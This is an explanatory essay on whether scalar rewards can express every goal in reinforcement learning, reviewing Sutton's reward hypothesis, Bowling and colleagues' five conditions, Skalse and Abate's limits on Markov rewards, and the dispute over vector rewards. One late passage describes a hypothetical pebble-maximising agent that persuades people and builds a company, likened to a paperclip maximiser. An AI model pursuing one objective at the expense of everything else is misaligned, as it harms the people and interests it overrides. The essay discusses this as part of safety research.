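In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a scalar signal that the agent receives. Reward here is not the same as pleasure. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training to achieve something later.

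In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, make a separate claim about intelligence. They suggest that abilities such as perception and language would emerge in an agent that maximised a simple reward in a rich enough environment. They also say that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem, and expect a solution to the general problem of maximising reward to cover it.

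Their example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, supports part of this. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Go players have to balance influence against territory, and AlphaZero learned to do so without a separate reward for either. Influence and territory matter only because they help to win, so winning determines how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Punctuality and safety may not serve any further goal of the robot's owner, and if they don't, there is no such goal to determine how to trade them off.

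A single choice reveals very little about whether a goal is scalar, which weakens the practical argument that an agent must in the end take one action. The robot can't take routes A and C at once, so whatever it does settles the trade-off between them. But if it takes route B, its owner might care most about the smaller of the two returns, might have a minimum level in mind, or might have picked one of several routes that nobody could rank. Choices imply a scalar reward only if they fit together in a particular way across many sets of options and gambles.

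### Which goals fit a scalar reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what that way is. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles over histories. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good. They also let the discount factor vary from step to step. A scalar reward that depends only on the latest step can then express the goal if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

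- Completeness, for gambles as well as for histories.
- Transitivity, likewise.
- Independence: anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

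John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that rankings with the first four properties are those that some utility u represents, in the sense that the better of two gambles is the one with the higher average u. The reward for a step could then be the amount by which it raises u, but computing that may require the whole history. The fifth condition removes the need for memory. Write tA for step t followed by the future A. The condition then says that

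u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

If B is the empty history, with a utility of zero, this becomes

u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

where r(t) is the utility of step t alone. This has the same form as the Bellman equation.

None of the five conditions refers to a learning algorithm, so the fact that backpropagation and Q-learning require a scalar objective is not evidence that a goal meets those conditions. Bowling and colleagues say that their result specifies what the reward hypothesis requires of goals, without affirming or refuting the hypothesis.

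Some goals that fail the fifth condition can easily be made to meet it. Suppose the robot passes two junctions, and its owner wants it to turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. For left-right to earn more than left-left, turning right at the second junction must earn more than turning left. But then right-right earns more than right-left, even though the owner prefers right-left. The designer can fix this by including the first turn in the state, so that the reward at the second junction can depend on it.

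Extra memory doesn't help with goals that violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on averages can cause such violations, and the robot's routes are an example. Suppose again that the owner wants as much punctuality as possible, as long as safety averages at least 4. Route C, which appears only in the coin tosses, scores 0 for punctuality and 10 for safety.

| Choice | Average punctuality | Average safety | Meets the constraint? |
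| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| A | 10 | 0 | No |
| Coin toss between B and C | 2 | 7 | Yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 | 5 | Yes |

The owner prefers route B to route A, but prefers a fair coin toss between A and C to one between B and C. No scalar reward can produce both preferences. If B has a higher expected reward than A, the toss between B and C also has a higher expected reward than the toss between A and C, though the difference is half as large.

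A defender of scalar rewards could call this goal incoherent because, when the coin selects A, the owner still ranks B higher. The owner could reply that the constraint applies to the average over many deliveries, so there is no reason to reconsider after each toss. The mathematics doesn't determine which of them is right, but it does show that the reward hypothesis depends on not counting an ordinary kind of instruction as a goal.

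Completeness is also open to dispute. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that anyone who writes a reward function assumes that any two values can be compared, though some philosophers think that happiness and justice cannot be. They recommend keeping rewards but being open to other ways of describing goals.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

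A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that such a reward can rank all policies in the same order as a given multi-objective task only if the task amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the objectives with fixed weights. The result parallels a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of several people.

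The task of maximizing the lowest expected return fails this test. In the robot example, routes A and C both have a lowest return of 0, so a reward that expressed the task would have to give them equal value. A coin toss between them would then have the same value, because its value is the average of theirs. But the toss has expected returns of 5 and 5, so it ranks above both routes on this task.

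Skalse and Abate offer a different intuition: the best next action may depend on how much of each reward the agent already has. That applies to tasks in which every run has to be balanced, but an agent can balance its average rewards by choosing randomly, without any memory, so the coin toss is the clearer reason here. The only exception to the result is when one objective's expected return is the lowest, or tied for lowest, under every policy, because the agent can then maximise that objective alone.

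The result is about ranking policies, which is much harder than making one policy optimal. For any deterministic stationary policy, a designer can give a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for every other action. A reward of 1 for route B and 0 for the rest would make the robot take B, even though no weighted sum of punctuality and safety does. In this weak sense, scalar rewards can produce any such policy, but the designer has to know in advance which policy they want. Rewarding only B also ranks D equal to A and C, although D has the second-highest minimum of the four routes. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training on complex problems rarely reaches the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

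They prove a similar result about risk. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can turn the return into its logarithm, or into any of the other standard risk-averse formulas. Silver and colleagues' claim about attitudes to risk can still hold, because they allow the environment's output, including the reward, to depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward at each step can then equal the change in the score. In the earlier example with rewards of (0, 3) and then (3, 0), the smaller total is 0 after the first step and 3 after the second, so the agent would receive 0 and then 3, which add up to the correct score of 3.

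This reply works for scores that apply to each run separately. It doesn't work for the task of raising the lowest average return, because under any scalar reward, even one that depends on the full history, the coin toss would still be worth the average of A and C.

Skalse and Abate also describe goals that concern what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A designer who knew the environment could penalise every state with no way back, but those states differ between environments, so no single reward expresses the instruction in all of them. Skalse and Abate stated their overall conclusion more bluntly in an earlier workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Given the replies available to defenders of the hypothesis, the later paper's title is closer to what they proved.

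### Learning a goal without a scalar reward

If premise 2 means that a system can learn a goal only when given a scalar reward for it, these tasks are counterexamples. Skalse and Abate suggest training directly on a smooth formula that combines the expected returns, such as a softened minimum. A policy-gradient method can estimate the gradient of each expected return and use the formula to weight these gradients.

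With the ordinary minimum, for example, a robot that takes A 80% of the time and C otherwise has average returns of 8 for punctuality and 2 for safety. Because safety is lower, the update puts all the weight on it and makes A less likely. If the probability of A falls below 50%, the weight moves to punctuality. With small steps, the robot ends up close to an even mixture. Each update follows the gradient of one number, but no single fixed reward would produce all the updates. Under a fixed reward, the expected total would be linear in the probability of A, so it would either be the same everywhere or be highest at 0% or 100%, and could not be highest only at 50%.

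Goals that violate continuity can also be learnable. In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if a ranking of gambles meets the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, a vector of utilities compared lexicographically can represent it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to sequences of decisions. In its main example, one outcome is so bad that any increase in its probability outweighs every other benefit. Continuity fails because no gamble between a good outcome and the disaster is exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome. Representing this goal therefore takes two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward if the agent does.

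Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite problem of this kind still has a deterministic stationary policy that is best from every state, provided the discount factors are below 1. With a fixed discount factor for each entry, a program could find such a policy in two stages. It would first solve for safety alone and keep only the safest actions in each state. It would then solve for the other reward using those actions. Each stage is a standard Bellman problem that maximizes a scalar, even though no scalar reward represents the goal across all gambles.

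The method depends on exact ties in safety, which noisy estimates from a neural network would rarely produce. Shakerinava and colleagues propose no new algorithm. They accept that strict priorities may be uncommon in practice and that a scalar may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

### The argument over vector rewards

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply to Silver and colleagues that vector rewards are the general case, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. Methods that handle any number of rewards therefore also work for a single reward, but the reverse may not be true.

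Each side is right about a different kind of generality. A program that handles vectors can also handle scalars. But once someone has supplied a formula for scoring each run, a scalar reward that depends on the past can represent the same goal as a vector reward. This may be why Sutton sees nothing separate to study. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* reports that he told Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". The equivalence does not hold in general when the formula applies to averages over runs, or when nobody has chosen a formula yet.

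Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that their own agents also turn vectors into scalars. A conventional agent receives rewards that someone has already combined into one number, whereas their agents receive the separate rewards and combine them themselves. The table shows how doing so differs from having a scalar goal.

| What the robot does | Scalar when it chooses? | Scalar reward fixed before training? | Scalar goal? |
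| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises punctuality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learns both returns, then applies weights | Yes | No | Yes, while the weights stay the same |
| Raises the lower average return | Yes, but it changes during training | No | No |
| Puts safety strictly first | One number, then another | No | No |

The main practical argument for keeping the components is that priorities change. In the stay-or-leave example, the agent should stay if the first objective has a weight of 0.7, but leave if the weight drops to 0.5. An agent that stored the vectors can calculate the new choice immediately, while one that stored only the weighted scores for 0.7 has to learn it from new rewards.

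A designer who expects the weights on different objectives to change can still use a scalar reward, by including the weights in the state and training the agent under many different settings. The agent may then adapt to a new setting without further training, but only if it generalises well from the ones it has seen. Even with vector rewards, an agent can't reweight an objective that its designer left out.

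Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley also argue that thresholds and other non-linear formulas force the designer to withhold all reward until the end of an episode, which slows learning. That isn't quite right, since the designer could reward changes in the score along the way. Their stronger point is that the agent would need to keep track of its totals and might as well use them directly. They concede that multi-objective methods usually need more computation, especially with many objectives, and that researchers have spent less time refining them.

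Vamplew and colleagues also object to scalar rewards on safety grounds. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns 1 for every round pebble it collects and so learns to use tools, persuade people and build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a powerful AI pursues paperclips at the expense of everything else, and they recommend separate objectives for safety and ethics. If they are right, that is a reason to avoid scalar rewards, but it isn't evidence that scalar rewards can't express a goal or produce intelligence.

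### From the training objective to the agent's goals

Even if training had to use a fixed scalar reward, the trained agent might not have a scalar goal. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to evolution, which they describe as optimising only reproductive fitness. Evolution still produced animals that seek food, water, company and sex, often without representing reproduction as a goal. The analogy is loose, since natural selection doesn't compute gradients, but it still shows that a process with one objective can produce something with several.

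Vamplew and colleagues go further and argue that an animal's objectives could not be combined into a single reward, because the animal must respond to pain immediately but can put off responding to hunger for hours or days. This is less convincing, because a single reward could depend on the animal's condition and give food more weight as hunger grew. Separate signals in the body also don't rule out a common scale when the animal decides what to do.

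Defenders of scalar rewards can appeal to the same difference between training and the trained agent. If training on one reward can produce several internal objectives, designers may not need to supply a vector of rewards. In a 2023 summary, also called *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew and colleagues accept that this could happen in theory, but they think building the objectives in is more practical than hoping an agent will discover them.

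More recent work has mostly accepted Bowling and colleagues' theorem but questioned how widely it applies. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the reward hypothesis as settled for the kind of goal-directed process it was meant to describe, but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences in a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank policies identically. Some languages can express more than Markov rewards can, including those for constrained, lexicographic and satisficing goals. Languages also differ in how easy they are to compute with, and Markov rewards are popular partly because they suit dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes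 value iteration. Abel and Ho suggest that researchers may have chosen the standard way of adding up rewards because it makes values easy to compute. If so, today's algorithms work well with scalar goals partly because of that choice, and their success is weak evidence about what goals can be.
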